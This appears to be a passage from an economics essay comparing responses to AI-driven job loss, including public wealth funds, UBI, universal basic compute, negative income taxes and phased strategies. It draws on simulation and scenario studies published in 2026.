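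A fund is a slow way to raise spending. To pay each American adult $12,000 a year from a 4% return, it would need $300,000 per adult, or about two and a half years of GDP in total. Norway's fund holds roughly that much per resident, after three decades of saving oil money. Giving people shares directly has the same problem. A $10,000 stake with a 2% dividend pays only $200 a year. If owners could sell their stakes, the poorest would probably sell first and have no dividend afterwards.

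Unlike fixed payments, a fund's dividends rise without a new law if automation moves income from wages to profits. But if the AI boom ends in a crash, the dividends fall just when demand is weak, so the fund should also hold investments outside AI.

Sharing profits does little by itself to slow automation. In the layoff-trap model, firms that gave workers all their profits would still automate 61% of tasks. If a fund held enough voting shares to control four of the model's seven firms and ran them jointly, those four would automate only 50% of tasks. But that arrangement would be a cartel, and people might not trust it to restrict only automation.

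*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes, a UBI and public ownership in a simulation with many individual households. It measures wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one household has everything. With no intervention, the coefficient settles at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a UBI leaves it near that level, while wealth taxes cut it to about 0.15. The UBI probably has little effect on the coefficient because people spend most of it. Their spending supports demand, but the same owners still receive the profits the next year.

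Wossnig also finds that governments with adequate taxes stay solvent and can build up a public fund from their surpluses. A government that promises a universal income without enough tax revenue falls into ever-growing debt. The simulation can't show whether a UBI would raise output, because it keeps output at potential and sets investment to whatever is left after consumption.

Its most useful result for this comparison concerns countries that import AI. In the version with Britain in mind, foreign owners collect about an eighth of output as licence fees. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or AI usage mostly miss these fees, but a tax on digital services sold in the country, or one withheld from payments abroad, can capture them. A public fund is another option because, as Trammell and Ho note, shareholders receive dividends regardless of where a company does business.

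Universal basic compute, Sam Altman's suggestion that each person receive a share of computing power, would put idle chips to use without anyone needing money. If the chips are already busy, these shares would take capacity from paying customers. Someone who needs groceries would have to sell their compute first, and the price may drop if millions of people sell at once.

A fixed allowance of tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure AI use, could also lose its value. Wossnig cites an argument that the price of a token has fallen about two-hundred-fold a year. At that rate, tokens worth $1,000 today would be worth only $5 in a year. A share of total computing capacity would hold its value better but provide a much less predictable income than cash.

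### Choosing before anyone knows how many jobs AI will take

Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, complain that the debate is split between those who treat AI as a normal technology and those who expect it to displace most workers. Choosing a policy then becomes an argument over whose forecast is right. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) consider several long-term scenarios for AI and the federal budget and conclude that policies suited to many of them would be especially valuable.

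The scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) differ widely. In the modest one, AI raises American unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, or about 170,000 people. Paying each of them $36,000 a year would cost about $6 billion. A $12,000 UBI would have the same gross cost as in any other scenario, even though there would be almost no lost demand to replace.

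In their extreme case, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That fall in the labour share is five times the one in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation. A universal payment makes more sense here, because payments to unemployed people would miss workers whose pay had fallen. It would also be easier to afford, because one year of such growth would add more output than the gross cost of the UBI.

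A government could therefore start with unemployment benefits and wage insurance, and prepare a universal payment in case job losses become too widespread for those programs to handle. Anthropic's plan follows a similar order. It also suggests paying firms to spread out their layoffs, which would give interest-rate cuts and new hiring more time to offset the job losses.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by economists at Google DeepMind, makes a similar comparison of eleven policies. It is one of the first essays from the DeepMind Institute, which the company launched in September 2026 to debate what should follow AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The criteria are how much agency and democratic power a policy gives people, how well it protects welfare, whether it holds up across scenarios, and whether governments could carry it out.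 Supporting total spending is not a separate criterion, so a policy could do well and still be a weak response to a slump.

A related Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies automatically, using multiple AI agents. Its assessments are therefore structured judgements rather than evidence of what the policies would do. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

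Since a negative income tax can leave people with the same money as a UBI, the main difference for demand is timing. If the tax office relies on last year's return, someone laid off in March is still treated as well paid until the following spring. The government could solve this by paying everyone each month and settling up at the end of the year, but that would be a UBI with an income tax.
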